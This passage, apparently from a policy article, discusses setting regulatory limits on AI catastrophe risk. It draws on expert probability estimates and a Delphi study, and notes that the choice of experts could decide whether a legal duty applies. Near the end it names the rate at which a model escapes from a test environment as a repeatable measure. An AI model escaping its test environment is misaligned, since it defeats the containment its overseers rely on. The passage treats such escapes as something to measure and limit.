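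A regulator could use such estimates to set a numerical limit. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, one researcher on a project to model AI risk recommends deciding which probabilities would change a decision before estimating the risk. IDM reports that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make countermeasures compulsory. In the Delphi study, five kinds of AI risk stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures. One was weapons and cyberattacks, and another was inequality and unemployment.

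If a legal duty began when experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, the choice of experts could decide whether it applied. A developer would want sceptics on the panel, while a campaigner might prefer the audience from Harvard. Limits on individual steps towards a catastrophe, such as how often a model escapes from a test environment, would be harder to manipulate because an outsider could repeat the test. Someone would still have to judge how many escapes make a catastrophe too likely.
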